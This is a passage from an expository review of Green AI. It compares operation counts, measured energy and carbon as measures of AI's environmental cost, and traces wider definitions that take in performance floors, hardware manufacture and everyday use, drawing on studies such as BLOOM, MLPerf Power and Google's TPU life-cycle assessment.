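A year later Patterson and colleagues summed up the choices as the "4Ms": model, machine, mechanization (using an efficient cloud data centre) and map (location). They applied all four by comparing the 2017 Transformer, run on a GPU in an average data centre, with Primer, a 2021 design of equal quality, run on Google's newest chips in a data centre with clean power.

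| Choice | Typical improvement | Transformer (2017) to Primer (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 5–10 times | 4.2 times |
| Machine | 2–5 times | 13.7 times |
| Data centre | 1.4–2 times | 1.4 times |
| Location (carbon only) | 5–10 times | about 9 times |

Together, the choices cut energy 83-fold and carbon 747-fold. Only the choice in the first row can change the operation count, so FPO would not reflect most of the improvement. Location alone can matter even more than the table suggests. Henderson and colleagues found that carbon emissions from the same translation experiments differed by up to 30 times between regions.

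The 747-fold carbon saving is measured against a chip that NVIDIA designed for graphics, running in an ordinary data centre on an ordinary grid, so a team that already uses modern chips in a clean region has already made most of it. Three of the four choices also favour renting from large cloud companies, including Google. Still, outsiders can check the arithmetic, and the advice doesn't depend on which cloud company a team uses.

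Patterson and colleagues also predicted that if the whole field followed these practices, the carbon footprint of training would level off and then shrink within the decade. The practices make each run more efficient but don't limit the number or size of runs. Meta has since reported emissions for its Llama 3 models that are about 20 times those of GPT-3.

### "Efficiency is Not Enough"

By 2023 the objection to FPO had grown into an objection to efficiency as a stand-in for environmental benefit. Wright, Igel and colleagues (2023), in *Efficiency is Not Enough*, set out three discrepancies between the two:

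1. Efficiency in computation, in energy and in carbon are different things, and improving one may not improve the others.
2. Efficiency has unexpected effects on operational emissions over a model's life, from development to daily use.
3. Efficiency leaves out the wider impacts of the hardware, and may make them worse.

Wright and colleagues used a dataset of 423,624 convolutional neural networks (the standard design for image recognition before Transformers), which records each network's size, training time, training energy and accuracy. Networks of the same size varied widely in training time. Energy didn't follow size closely, or training time one-to-one. Wright and colleagues attribute this to design choices that barely affect the parameter count, such as shortcut connections between layers, normalisation steps and the choice of activation function (the simple formula applied to each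 layer's output).

This adds to the VGG result without contradicting it. VGG's versions differ mainly in how much of the same computation they do, while these networks, though all of one broad type, also differ in the kind of computation they do. The analysis covers size and time but not FPO, so it supports the general point about proxies better than it supports any claim about operation counts.

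Wright and colleagues collected carbon intensities for electricity in Denmark, London and Edinburgh from 2019 to 2023. The averages were very different in the three places, and intensity in each varied widely from hour to hour, with occasional sharp peaks. The researchers then calculated what the 423,624 networks would have emitted had training started at different times in Denmark. Emissions changed greatly with the season and time of day, and were very different from estimates based on an average intensity. A team that multiplies its electricity use by an annual figure may therefore greatly overestimate or underestimate its emissions, even if it measured the electricity perfectly.

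The second discrepancy is supported more by examples than by data. Distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one, saves energy in use but requires training the large model first. A team can often schedule training for hours when electricity is low-carbon, but an assistant that must answer immediately has to run when its users ask. More efficient training can also encourage researchers to run more experiments, an instance of the rebound effect. The third discrepancy covers mining, manufacturing, water use and electronic waste, which measures of operational efficiency leave out.

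They propose systems thinking, the study of how the parts of a complex system affect one another. They give the example of mixed precision, which stores some numbers with fewer digits to save computation. On its own, it should cut energy use. But a faster model may attract more users, justify more hardware and lead its developers to run more trials, so they want the assessment to include these effects.

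Wright and colleagues still think efficiency is worth pursuing, and mainly ask researchers to say which kind they mean. This request is easy to act on and supported by good evidence. Systems thinking is harder to apply because it identifies what to assess but gives no rule for deciding which of two systems is greener.

### Measurements on language models in 2026

The results so far concern image classifiers and early language models, on chips that are now several generations old. Newer evidence on current language models is more favourable to FPO in some conditions than in others.

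Chung and colleagues measured GPU energy for 46 models in 1,858 configurations, on NVIDIA's H100 and B200 chips with the kind of software that commercial services use. Changing the batch size, the number of requests a chip handles at once, could change the energy per token (a word or part of a word) by a factor of three to five. The arithmetic per token barely depends on batch size, so FPO would stay almost the same. Storing numbers in 8 bits instead of 16 should reduce the energy per operation, but it used up to 56% more energy at small batch sizes and usually saved energy only at large ones.

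Sparse language models can save energy, but not in proportion to the arithmetic they avoid. A mixture-of-experts version of Alibaba's Qwen 3 uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters per token, while a conventional version uses all of its 32 billion. The sparse model uses about a tenth as many parameters per token, but needed only 3.56 times less energy. A larger sparse version, which uses 22 billion of its 235 billion parameters per token, does less arithmetic than the 32-billion model but needed more energy, because its parameters had to be spread over more chips.

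The type of task had the largest effect on energy use. One Qwen 3 model used 95 joules (0.026 Wh) for an average conversational reply and 2,192 joules (0.61 Wh) for an answer to a hard science question with reasoning switched on. The science answers were 11 times longer, which an operation count would include. Each token also took about twice the energy, largely because long answers fill the chip's memory and leave room for fewer requests at once.

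In *Beyond FLOPs*, Barba Roque, Cruz and Panichella (2026) compared FPO directly with energy use. They distilled small models for two programming tasks and measured the energy each used to process a test set. For spotting duplicated code, they found no significant relationship between FPO and energy. One model did 12 times as many operations as another but used little more than half the energy. For predicting security flaws, the relationship was clear, though with large exceptions.

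Barba Roque and colleagues then had an automated search minimise predicted energy instead of FPO. For detecting duplicated code, the median model used about a third less energy while doing more operations. For detecting security flaws, median energy was higher, though the difference was not statistically significant. The benefit of targeting energy depends on how accurately it is predicted.

The best recent evidence for operation counts comes from almost 3,000 short training jobs that Enskat and Wiesner (2026) ran on six types of GPU for *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation*. MFU, or model FLOPs utilization, is the rate at which a chip performs the operations a model needs, divided by the chip's peak rate. A straight line relating MFU to power fitted every chip, with errors of around 10%. Fitting a separate line for each combination of chip, numerical precision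 and batch size cut the error to around 1%.

The line fails when the chip handles one example at a time. At batch size 1, MFU was below 1.3%, compared with 28–44% at batch size 128, but the chips still drew about 60% as much power as at the larger size. Each useful operation therefore took at least a dozen times as much energy. Even where the method works, it needs the speed of the run and a calibration for every chip, so FPO predicts energy well only when combined with information about the hardware. *From Tokens to Watt-hours*, a 2026 method for estimating the energy of language-model answers, also starts from FPO and adds calibrated factors for memory traffic.

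### The case for operation counts, and what each unit suits

Operation counts still serve their original purpose, which was to compare algorithms regardless of the chip, the year or the local grid. If a team compares its new model with an energy figure published in 2017, most of the apparent gain may come from newer hardware, which accounted for a factor of 13.7 in the Primer example. The team could still use an operation count from 2017 to compare the algorithms.

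For large training runs, the count is also a better guide to energy than the image-classifier results suggest. Patterson and colleagues published both figures for five language models, and dividing one by the other gives the last column here:

| Model | Operations (billion trillion) | Energy (MWh) | kWh per billion billion operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 314 | 1,287 | 4.1 |
| Meena | 112 | 232 | 2.1 |
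| Switch Transformer | 82 | 179 | 2.2 |
| T5 | 41 | 86 | 2.1 |
| GShard | 13 | 24 | 1.8 |

The models rank in the same order by either measure. The four Google models ran on the same type of chip and differ by only about 20% in energy per operation, although two of them are sparse. GPT-3, which ran on NVIDIA chips, used about twice as much energy per operation. Five models are a small sample, but they fit the finding that FPO works reasonably well when large models keep their chips busy.

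Operation counts can differ between laboratories because researchers count differently. The 2019 proposal counted multiplications and additions separately, but many chips do one of each in a single step. According to *Dissecting FLOPs along input dimensions for GreenAI cost estimations* (2021), researchers usually count the combined steps, which gives about half the total. *Compute-Efficient Deep Learning* (2022) notes that FLOPs have no formal, universal definition. Researchers can solve this by stating their counting rule, which is easier than publishing an exact record of their hardware.

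FPO therefore suits comparisons between algorithms, especially similar ones, and planning before hardware is available. Measured energy suits the choice between complete systems, such as two models that a company might run on its own servers. The comparison needs the same chip and a realistic batch size, or the result may reflect the test conditions more than the models. Carbon suits decisions about a particular run, including where and when to do it, and claims about its effect on the climate.

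Researchers who distrust FPO don't necessarily want to rank algorithms by carbon. Henderson and colleagues ranked game-playing programs by energy, because carbon emissions also depend on when and where an experiment runs, which may have nothing to do with the algorithm. For anyone who wants carbon units, they suggest using one fixed carbon intensity for every entry.

Suppose the team in the invented 1,000 kWh run adopts a model that needs 36% fewer operations and, as with the Evolved Transformer on older GPUs, uses 16% less electricity. At site P, its emissions fall from 480 kg to about 403 kg. If the team keeps the old model and moves to site Q, they fall to 60 kg. Only the new model reduces FPO, but the move cuts carbon emissions by about five times as much. A conference reviewer should care about the new model because every later user can benefit from it, while the company's sustainability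 officer should care more about the move. Doing both would cut emissions to about 50 kg.

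## 2021–2023: Green AI as the same performance for less cost

Neither of Schwartz and colleagues' definitions sets a minimum accuracy, so a model that performs badly could meet either one. Later papers often summarise Green AI as getting the same results with fewer resources. This adds a minimum, so a system that uses fewer resources but is less accurate no longer qualifies.

### How a performance floor entered the definition

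Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) described the field's goal in *A Survey on Green Deep Learning* as "to yield novel results with lightweight and efficient technologies". The phrase "novel results" comes from Schwartz and colleagues, but the survey replaces their condition on computing cost with a type of technology. It covers compact networks, energy-efficient training and inference, and efficient use of data. Its examples include compression (shrinking a trained model) and distillation.

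This target still has no accuracy requirement, but engineers tend to apply one when they use the methods. They compare a compressed model with the original and count the work as a success if the smaller model is nearly as good. A reader who learns about Green AI from a list of compression methods could easily conclude that matching the original is part of the definition.

In 2022, Patterson and colleagues wrote that the 747-fold carbon saving from the 2017 Transformer to Primer came "while maintaining the same quality", and elsewhere "without loss of accuracy". These phrases described their own comparison and were not a definition of Green AI, which they summarised as a focus on computing efficiency as well as model quality.

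Other summaries went further. Barbierato and Gatti (2024), in *Toward Green AI*, credit Schwartz and colleagues with asking for "both innovative and accurate results" without more computation, though the original sentence doesn't mention accuracy. *Uncovering Energy-Efficient Practices in Deep Learning Training* (2023) is closer to the original, describing computational cost as "a primary metric next to accuracy". The requirement to maintain performance has lasted, however. *Green AI: Systematic Review and Guidelines for Sustainability in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) looks for methods that cut emissions "without compromising model performance", and even Rojahn and Grum, whose definition covers the whole life cycle, begin from "maintaining task performance".

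Under the 2019 wording, Green AI research has to produce new results of any kind without increasing computation, whereas under the newer summary it has to reduce cost without making the results worse.

Google's GLaM, a language model from 2021, outscored GPT-3, and Patterson and colleagues report that training it took 2.8 times less energy and emitted about 14 times less carbon. They add that if Google had trained GLaM only until it matched GPT-3, the energy and emissions would have halved again. About half of GLaM's training energy therefore went into outperforming GPT-3. Both versions use less energy than GPT-3 did, but the shorter training run better fits the goal of getting the same performance with the least energy.

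### Three ways to state the trade-off

Suppose a team is choosing among several models. Let P(m) be the performance of model m on an agreed test and C(m) its cost, in whichever unit the team has chosen. There are at least three ways to turn "good performance at low cost" into a rule:

- Floor: among the models with P(m) ≥ p, choose the one with the lowest C(m). The value p is the performance constraint.
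- Budget: among the models with C(m) ≤ c, choose the one with the highest P(m).
- Frontier: report every model that no other model beats. Model m drops out only if another is at least as good on both performance and cost, and strictly better on one of them. The models that remain form the Pareto frontier.

Here are four hypothetical models for the same classification task. The energy figures are for training on the same type of chip, and model A is the existing baseline.

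| Model | Accuracy | Energy | Extra energy per extra point of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 85% | 5 kWh | – |
| B | 89.5% | 40 kWh | 8 kWh |
| A | 90% | 100 kWh | 120 kWh |
| D | 91% | 400 kWh | 300 kWh |

If the minimum accuracy is 89%, three models qualify, and B uses the least energy. If the energy budget is 100 kWh, D exceeds it, and A is the most accurate of the rest. If the minimum accuracy is 90.5%, only D qualifies, so the "green" choice uses ten times as much energy as B. All four models are on the frontier because each uses less energy than every more accurate model. A fifth model with 89% accuracy at 60 kWh would not be on the frontier, since B is more accurate and uses less energy.

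Taken literally, "the same performance" means at least 90%, so the team should keep A. B uses 60% less energy but falls half a point short. Few engineers would apply the rule that strictly, but the result then depends on how much tolerance they allow. B qualifies only if the tolerance is at least 0.5 points.

The two Schwartz wordings lead to different answers again. Both concern research papers, so this comparison assumes that B, C and D each involve something new and that operation counts rise and fall with the energy figures.

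| Rule | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Floor of 89% | B |
| Floor of 90% | A |
| Floor of 90.5% | D |
| Budget of 100 kWh | A |
| Frontier | All four |
| 2019 wording, with A as the baseline | B and C qualify |
| 2020 wording | B, C and D can all qualify, if their authors weighed the cost |

In effect, the 2019 wording sets a limit on computation but no goal to maximise, so C passes even if 85% is useless to everyone, and D fails even if the task needs 90.5%. That makes sense for a conference that wants to encourage new ideas, some of which start out less accurate than the old ones, but it would make little sense for a hospital choosing software.

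The frontier includes the best model for every accuracy floor and energy budget, so readers must decide how much accuracy is worth to them before they can choose one. In the table, B is the best choice for readers willing to use between 8 and 120 kWh for an extra point of accuracy, and A is best for those willing to use between 120 and 300 kWh. Reporting the frontier comes closest to what Schwartz and colleagues suggested in 2019, which was that papers plot accuracy against the amount of computation used. In the journal version, Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues (2020) say that Green AI promotes "favorable performance/efficiency trade-offs" but do not specify how favourable a trade-off must be.

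Dividing accuracy by energy hides the choice without removing it. C gets 17 points per kWh, against 0.9 for A. On a yes-or-no task with equal numbers of each answer, random guessing would be 50% accurate for almost no energy, so it would beat all four models on this measure.

Real frontiers have much the same shape as the invented one. *Pimp My LLM* (2026) tested code-writing language models under many inference settings and scored them by the share of programming problems they solved on the first attempt. The best score was 80%, and the settings in that top range used up to 66% more energy than the balanced ones. But a frontier for one situation may not hold for another. *Attention to Detail* (2026) varied three settings in vLLM, a common program for running language models, and found that their effects on energy and speed depended strongly on the model and the workload.

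### Who sets the floor

Changing the floor in the example changed the verdict from B to D, a tenfold difference in energy, so it matters who sets the floor. Academic AI usually takes the best published score as its reference point, and that score keeps rising. Once D appears, the floor becomes 91%, and A and B no longer qualify.

Suppose a team then reaches 91% with 200 kWh, half of what D needed. The next record-holder reaches 92% with 1,200 kWh, and another team cuts that to 600 kWh. Each efficiency paper correctly reports a 50% saving, yet the energy needed for an acceptable model has risen from A's 100 kWh to 600 kWh. A defender of the practice can fairly reply that without those papers the figure would be 1,200 kWh, and that users get a better model. The floor rule measures savings against what would otherwise have happened, and it does not stop the total from rising.

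*The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) finds that training impacts have grown despite carbon-saving measures. This is evidence against the idea that better practice would be enough, but it doesn't strictly refute Patterson and colleagues' forecast of a plateau, which assumed that the whole field would adopt their advice.

The alternative is to set the minimum performance by what the task needs. The *Guide IA Frugale*, a French guide to frugal AI, defines its subject as "Performance that meets the need at lower cost/impact". If a task needs only 85%, C is enough, at an eightieth of D's energy, and it remains enough when someone publishes a better score. But a task's need is harder to look up than a record score, and the person who states it may be selling the larger model.

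### Savings at a fixed quality

MLPerf, the industry's standard set of AI speed tests, has a working version of the floor rule. In *MLPerf Power*, Tschand, Raghunath Rajan and colleagues (2024) describe an extension that measures energy, and analyse 1,841 results from 60 systems, from tiny sensors to data-centre machines. For most tests, the score is the number of samples (such as images or text requests) processed per joule. Submitters have to follow shared rules, and a committee reviews their results before publication.

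One of their case studies concerns quantisation, which stores a model's numbers with fewer digits. Submitters who applied it aggressively while still meeting the benchmark's accuracy target got up to 70% more work from each joule, or about 41% less energy per sample. In another comparison, on similar hardware, software changes that reduced speed by less than 1% improved energy efficiency by up to 28%. Over the years, efficiency has risen most in tests on tiny devices, more than 1,000-fold in one case, but these gains have levelled off. In data centres, it rose most on new language-model tests, more than 100-fold in about a year.

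A consortium of more than 20 organisations sets these targets, including NVIDIA, Intel, AMD and Google, which make the chips that the tests compare. It revises the tests with each version and added large language models in version 3.1. Most people who know how to write a fair test work for such companies, and outsiders can check the published results, but the companies still decide which tasks are tested. Tschand and colleagues note that newer generative models use orders of magnitude more energy per answer than older ones, so energy use can rise despite a 100-fold gain on one test as customers move to heavier models.

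Their training results also show that speed can count as performance, along with accuracy. When submitters used 64 times as many chips for the same task, training took 93% less time but 3.8 times as much energy. The smaller cluster is greener if only the quality of the finished model counts, but it may be too slow for a team with a deadline.

Methods that save energy when a model answers users raise the same question. *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference* (2026) reviews many of them and finds that several, including an adaptive form of quantisation, maintain or improve accuracy. Across the methods reviewed, energy use follows response time more closely than it follows accuracy, and energy use and response time usually fall together. But speculative beam decoding, which preserves accuracy, adds enough overhead that it suits applications where users can wait. A minimum standard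 based only on accuracy would count it as saving energy with no loss in performance.

Choosing a smaller model can save energy without any new technique. *Small is Sufficient* (da Silva Barros, Giroire and colleagues, 2025) compared the best-scoring model for each of the most popular tasks on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, with a smaller one that balanced score and energy use well. On average, the smaller model used 65.8% less energy and scored 3.9% lower. For translation, one model used 442 joules and scored 32.1, while a smaller version used 111 joules and scored 32.0.

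The savings were largest for tasks that researchers have worked on for a long time, at 80.6% for speech recognition compared with 36% for mathematical reasoning. Small models have had time to catch up with large ones on these older tasks. On newer tasks, requiring a score near the best leaves little room for savings, and accepting a lower score means a greater loss of performance for the user.

da Silva Barros and colleagues also estimated what would happen if everyone who uses a model larger than the balanced one switched to it. The energy for running AI models would fall by 27.8%, much less than 65.8%, because many people already use small models. Scores would rise by 4% on average, since some popular models are both larger and worse than the balanced choice. If everyone moved to the best-scoring models instead, energy use would rise by 111%. So the same group of balanced models saves two-thirds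 or just over a quarter, depending on whether the comparison is with the best models available or with the ones that people use.

The estimates are rough. The team measured some models directly and inferred the rest from their size. It weighted tasks by downloads, which are an imperfect guide to how often people run a model. The scores also come from different scales, so a 3.9% loss doesn't mean the same thing in every task. Switching does seem to produce a saving, but its size depends on how much quality loss the team allowed. The 27.8% figure applies to one tolerance, and when the team allowed a much larger drop in quality, 16.1% overall, the saving reached 74%.

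### The case for the narrow definition

The best argument for "same performance, lower cost" is that a team can test it. If the team trains two models on the same data and chips and runs both on the same test, the difference in energy comes from the design. The measuring tools are accurate enough for this. Da Silva Barros and colleagues compared their software, which reads the chips' built-in sensors, with a physical power meter and found an average difference of 3.42%. Claims about a model's effect on the world's emissions are much harder to check.

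A narrow test also credits efficiency gains to the people responsible for them. Tschand and colleagues deliberately leave out power usage effectiveness (PUE), a measure of data center efficiency, because an efficient building could hide an inefficient computing system. By the same reasoning, a system should not get credit for running on a cleaner grid.

Green AI in the narrow sense also saves money, so whoever pays for the electricity has a reason to prefer B to A even if they don't care about the climate. In 2020, Schwartz and colleagues thought that rising prices might eventually force even rich laboratories to become efficient. Tschand and colleagues attribute the rapid gains on language-model tests partly to intense commercial interest.

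If companies would have cut their costs anyway, a green label rewards them for nothing extra. Schwartz and colleagues noted in 2019 that engineers mostly pursued efficiency for reasons other than the environment, such as fitting models onto phones. The commercial motive also weakens once savings reduce accuracy. Barbierato and Gatti expect that, unless training and inference become cleaner, production systems will have to accept lower accuracy, which will conflict with the aims of the major AI vendors. A minimum performance standard set at the vendors' own level would never require them to accept that loss.

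Researchers also do not always take advantage of being able to measure. Of the 75 peer-reviewed studies in the 2026 systematic review, 62 reported an energy-related figure, but only 29 named the tool they had used. Papers proposing new techniques often gave a percentage improvement without explaining the calculation. These gaps weaken the published comparisons more than the definition, since better reporting would fix them.

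### What a fixed-performance test misses

Better reporting can't reveal costs that the test leaves out. If the test measures cost as energy, it doesn't account for site Q being cleaner than site P. It also doesn't account for whether a model has a thousand users or a billion, or whether its task is important.

A comparison of cost at equal performance can even get the energy wrong if it covers only one stage of a model's life. *Full-Cycle Energy Consumption Benchmark for Low-Carbon Computer Vision* (2021) faults Schwartz and colleagues for neglecting the energy used in training, and proposes measuring energy over a model's whole life at different levels of use. This criticism is wrong about their proposal, because their equation includes the training data and every experiment. It applies better to much of the efficiency work of the time, which Schwartz and colleagues themselves criticized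 for looking mainly at inference.

In the invented example, suppose the team made B by distilling it from A. The 40 kWh in the table leaves out the 100 kWh used to make A, so a team starting from nothing would need 140 kWh. If A uses 1 Wh per answer and B uses 0.4 Wh, B saves enough energy to offset its own 40 kWh only after about 67,000 answers. A popular product would reach that number in minutes, but a research prototype might never reach it.

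Hardware is a harder problem because saving electricity can increase other environmental impacts. Suppose the team trains A again on new chips and uses 50 kWh instead of 100, with the same 90% accuracy. Under the floor rule this is a clear success, and the more often the team replaces its chips, the better its record will look. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* describes this as impact shifting, because frequent replacement can reduce the energy used in operation while increasing the carbon emissions and metal use of manufacturing, and newer, more efficient chips also have a greater manufacturing impact.

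## 2022–2025: Hardware manufacture and everyday use are added

From 2022, researchers began to count the carbon emitted in making AI hardware and to include the everyday use of models after training. The hardware life cycle consists of mining, chip making, assembly, transport, use, and recycling or disposal. The model life cycle consists of collecting and cleaning data, experiments (many of which fail), the final training run, and use. The two overlap only while the hardware is running the model, so assessors have to decide how much of the carbon from mining and chip making to assign to each model.

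### Meta's account of its own AI

*Sustainable AI* (Wu, Raghavendra and colleagues, 2022) examined only the environmental costs of AI at Meta, where most of its authors worked. About 10% of the power capacity that Meta devoted to AI went to experiments, 20% to training and 70% to inference. Most earlier estimates had covered only training.

Inference took 65% of the resources for Meta's main language model but only about half for the five recommendation models that Wu and colleagues examined. Meta also retrained models repeatedly, its search models every hour and its translation models every week. For one recommendation model, storing and processing the data took 31% of the energy, experiments and training 29%, and inference 40%, so counting only from the experiments onward would have missed almost a third of it.

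To add manufacturing, Wu and colleagues gave each task a share of the carbon emitted in making its machines:

Embodied carbon of a task = (time the task occupies the machine ÷ machine's lifetime) × carbon emitted in making the machine

"Sustainable AI: Environmental Implications, Challenges and Opportunities" (2022) estimated that manufacturing caused about 30% of the carbon from Meta's large AI tasks and electricity about 70%, using the carbon intensity of the local grids. With solar power, manufacturing became the larger part. The estimate assumed that servers last three to five years and are busy 30–60% of the time. There was no manufacturing figure for a server full of GPUs, so the paper used Apple's figure for a desktop computer with two graphics cards.

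A desktop computer is a poor stand-in for an AI server, so the 30% is a rough guess. The paper's more lasting contribution is its list of cases in which reducing one kind of carbon increases the other. Moving work to the sunniest hours lowers operational emissions, but a company needs spare servers to do the work then, and manufacturing them emits carbon. Some recommendation models take longer to train but need much less memory, which raises operational emissions and lowers manufacturing emissions. Electricity use alone doesn't show either trade-off. *Beyond Efficiency*, a follow-up by Wu, Acun and colleagues (2024), added the construction of the data centres.

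### BLOOM and the widening boundary

BLOOM is an open language model with 176 billion parameters. A workshop of more than a thousand researchers built it and trained it in 2022 on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer. In *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM*, Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat (2023) calculated the model's emissions several times, counting another source of emissions each time.

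| What the total covers | CO2e |
|---|---|
| Electricity for the chips during the final training run | 24.7 tonnes |
| The same, plus idle power, cooling and networks | 39.3 tonnes |
| The same, plus a share of making the servers and chips | 50.5 tonnes |
| The whole project, including other models and tests | 123.8 tonnes |

The total doubles between the first row and the third, although the model and the training run are the same. To estimate the 11.2 tonnes for manufacturing, Luccioni and colleagues assumed that making each server emitted 2,500 kg of CO2e and making each GPU emitted 150 kg. They also assumed a six-year life and 85% use, which is about 44,700 working hours. This works out to 56 g per server-hour and about 3 g per GPU-hour, and BLOOM used roughly 135,000 server-hours and 1.08 million GPU-hours.

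The 39.3 tonnes in the second row is too high because Luccioni and colleagues assumed that every chip drew its maximum rated 400 watts, then added idle power, which the 400 watts already partly includes. They also measured the system's draw during training at 200 kilowatts, which comes to about 32 tonnes over 118 days. The last row seems too low. It adds 73.3 tonnes, apparently the idle power and manufacturing for the whole project, to the final model's 50.5. Adding the 73.3 instead to the 66.3 tonnes from the chips' electricity for the whole project gives about 140.

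The correction doesn't change the main finding about experiments. The final run used only 37% of the project's chip electricity. The rest includes the electricity for a 104-billion-parameter model, which used well over half as much as BLOOM. Some of the intermediate models were useful, and the workshop released several, so it would be unfair to call the other 63% waste.

Luccioni and colleagues also measured BLOOM in use, on 16 GPUs in a Google data centre in the United States. Over 18 days it answered 230,768 requests and used 914 kWh, or about 4 Wh per request. Roughly three-quarters of the energy went on keeping the model in memory. The service emitted about 19 kg a day, so it would have needed more than seven years to match the 50.5 tonnes from training. BLOOM was a lightly used research model answering requests one at a time, and a popular product would match its training emissions much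 sooner.

### A second account from the same supercomputer

In *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (January 2026), Léobet, Lavallée and Lorré made a similar assessment of a smaller French model trained on newer chips at Jean Zay, and estimated its training footprint at 21.1 tonnes. Manufacturing, together with small amounts from refrigerant leaks and emergency diesel, accounted for 46% of the annual footprint of the part of the machine that trained Lucie, compared with 22% for BLOOM.

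Most of the difference in the manufacturing share comes from the carbon intensity each study used for French electricity, not from hardware becoming dirtier to make. Luccioni and colleagues used 57 g of CO2e per kWh, while Léobet and colleagues used 21.7 g. With 57 g, the manufacturing share in the newer study would be about 25%. At the 2025 world average of 435 g, it would be 4%.

The newer study also counts the manufacture of storage, power supply equipment and the cooling system. Together these make up more of the annual manufacturing figure than the servers and chips, which account for 39%. The BLOOM account left all three out for lack of information, but its widest total included failed runs and early experiments, which Léobet and colleagues did not count.

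### Google's chips from mine to scrapyard

*Life-Cycle Emissions of AI Hardware* (Schneider, Xu and colleagues, 2025) assessed five versions of Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), an accelerator for AI, from raw materials to disposal. The researchers worked for Google, which gave them an advantage over those who had used stand-ins. For each chip they counted its manufacture, a share of the server that hosts it, a share of the building, and the electricity it uses over six years, measured across Google's data centres. They left out racks, network equipment and separate storage.

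The embodied footprint ranged from 386 kg for the smallest chip, from 2020, to 1,101 kg for a large chip from 2023. The 2024 v6e had an embodied footprint of 692 kg. The TPU itself accounted for less than half of that, while the server's ordinary processors and memory added 260 kg and the building added 109 kg.

Whether 692 kg is a large share depends on the emissions from electricity use. Schneider and colleagues calculated the v6e's operational emissions under three accounting rules and for a hypothetical future in which clean power covers 90% of Google's demand, hour by hour and in every location.

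| How the electricity is counted | Carbon intensity | Electricity over six years | Embodied share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location-based (the local grid's mix) | 366 g per kWh | 5,759 kg | 11% |
| Clean power counts only in the hour and place of use | 212 g | 3,305 kg | 17% |
| Market-based (clean power matched over the year) | 135 g | 2,141 kg | 24% |
| Imagined 90% clean power | 31 g | 509 kg | 58% |

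Google's location-based share of about 10% is much lower than Meta's 30%. The shorter hardware lifetimes and idle time in the Meta estimate probably explain much of the gap, since both assign more manufacturing carbon to each hour of work. Schneider and colleagues conclude that engineers should work on energy efficiency and clean power first, because most of the carbon comes from electricity use. This is sound advice for a company on an ordinary grid.

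To compare chips of different speeds, they divided lifetime emissions by the FPO the chips actually performed and called the result compute carbon intensity. It fell by about two-thirds between the 2020 v4i and the v6e, from 460 to 156 g per billion billion operations. Making a v6e emits 1.8 times as much as making a v4i, but the newer chip does so much more work that manufacturing emissions per operation also fell by two-thirds.

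This only partly answers the concern that frequent hardware replacement moves emissions from the data centre to the factory. Schneider and colleagues ran the same two training jobs on the v6e and its predecessor, the v5e, and total emissions per step fell by 39% and 27%, less than the fleet-wide figures suggest. Those totals also include the old chip's manufacturing emissions, which have already been emitted if a company owns a working v5e. Without them, the larger job emits 0.335 g per step on the old chip, from electricity alone, and 0.307 g on the new one, from electricity and manufacture together, a saving of 8%. With electricity at 31 g per kWh, the figures are 0.077 g for the old chip and 0.114 g for the new one, so keeping the old chip is better.

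Other evidence suggests that making a chip now emits more than it used to. Morand, Névéol and Ligozat (2026), in *The Rising Unsustainability of AI Graphics Cards Production*, estimated the footprint of making 174 Nvidia workstation cards released from 2013 to 2024. Their estimates, which combine emissions from the processor and memory with a fixed amount for everything else, rose from about 50 kg per card to about 200 kg. Nvidia was also selling more cards. Making the AI cards it sold between October 2023 and September 2024 emitted an estimated 698,000 tonnes (range 430,000 to 1.07 million).

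Chip design affects how fast embodied emissions grow. In *Embodied Emissions of 2.5D and 3D Scaling in Chipletized GPUs*, Watson, Singh and colleagues (2026) modelled doubling a GPU's computing units and memory. Placing the extra parts side by side raised embodied emissions by 141%, and stacking them raised emissions by 89%. Manufacturing the side-by-side chip therefore emits more per unit of computing capacity than manufacturing the original, while manufacturing the stacked chip emits slightly less.

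### Everyday use, measured by the prompt

Google's prompt study similarly starts with the energy the chip uses during inference, then adds the rest of the system. The full-system figure for the median Gemini prompt is 0.24 Wh, 2.4 times the chip-only figure of 0.10 Wh from the most efficient data centres.

Elsworth and colleagues argue that the wider boundary matters because it changes what engineers try to improve. An operator judged on chip energy has no reason to reduce the number of idle servers. Using the full-system measure, they report that energy per median prompt fell 33-fold in a year, with better models and software contributing a factor of 23 and busier machines another 1.4. Carbon per prompt fell 44-fold, partly because Google's electricity became cleaner on the market-based measure.

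The 33-fold fall applies to the median prompt, and the service's total energy use could have changed quite differently. Elsworth and colleagues calculated the average energy per prompt for each model behind Gemini, ranked the models by that average, and reported the figure for the model that served the median prompt. If Google moves ordinary questions to a small model, it saves energy on those questions and the median drops to that model's average, even if the heaviest prompts use as much energy as before.

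Hardware emissions per prompt also fell, by a factor of 36, because each prompt needed less machine time. Manufacturing a server emits the same amount of carbon however many prompts it later processes, so the amount per prompt falls as it processes more. Dividing by prompts is right for comparing two ways to answer a question, but misleading for deciding whether Google should buy fewer servers.

The prompt study excludes training, and the BLOOM study could cover use only through a short trial. No public assessment yet covers a heavily used model from its data to its last answer, partly because outsiders can't see how much such a model is used. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* excludes inference, noting that including it would require access to information about users.

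### The life-cycle definition

By 2024, research had moved well beyond the original definition of Green AI. In *Towards Green AI*, Clemm and Wimalawarne (2024) began with the 2020 definition by Schwartz and colleagues, which covers research that takes computational cost into account, and then proposed a much wider one. Their definition includes any method or measure that "aims to minimize or avoid any category of environmental impact" during an AI system's life cycle. They list embodied and operational carbon, efficient and circular use of materials, and possibly others such as water.

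Unlike the 2020 wording, the new definition doesn't require novel results, so it covers products as well as papers. It also covers actions that involve no computer science, such as a company repairing its servers to keep them for two more years, even though its operation counts stay the same. Counting operations is now one of many tools. The definition excludes social and economic effects because Clemm and Wimalawarne use "green" and "sustainable" only for environmental effects.

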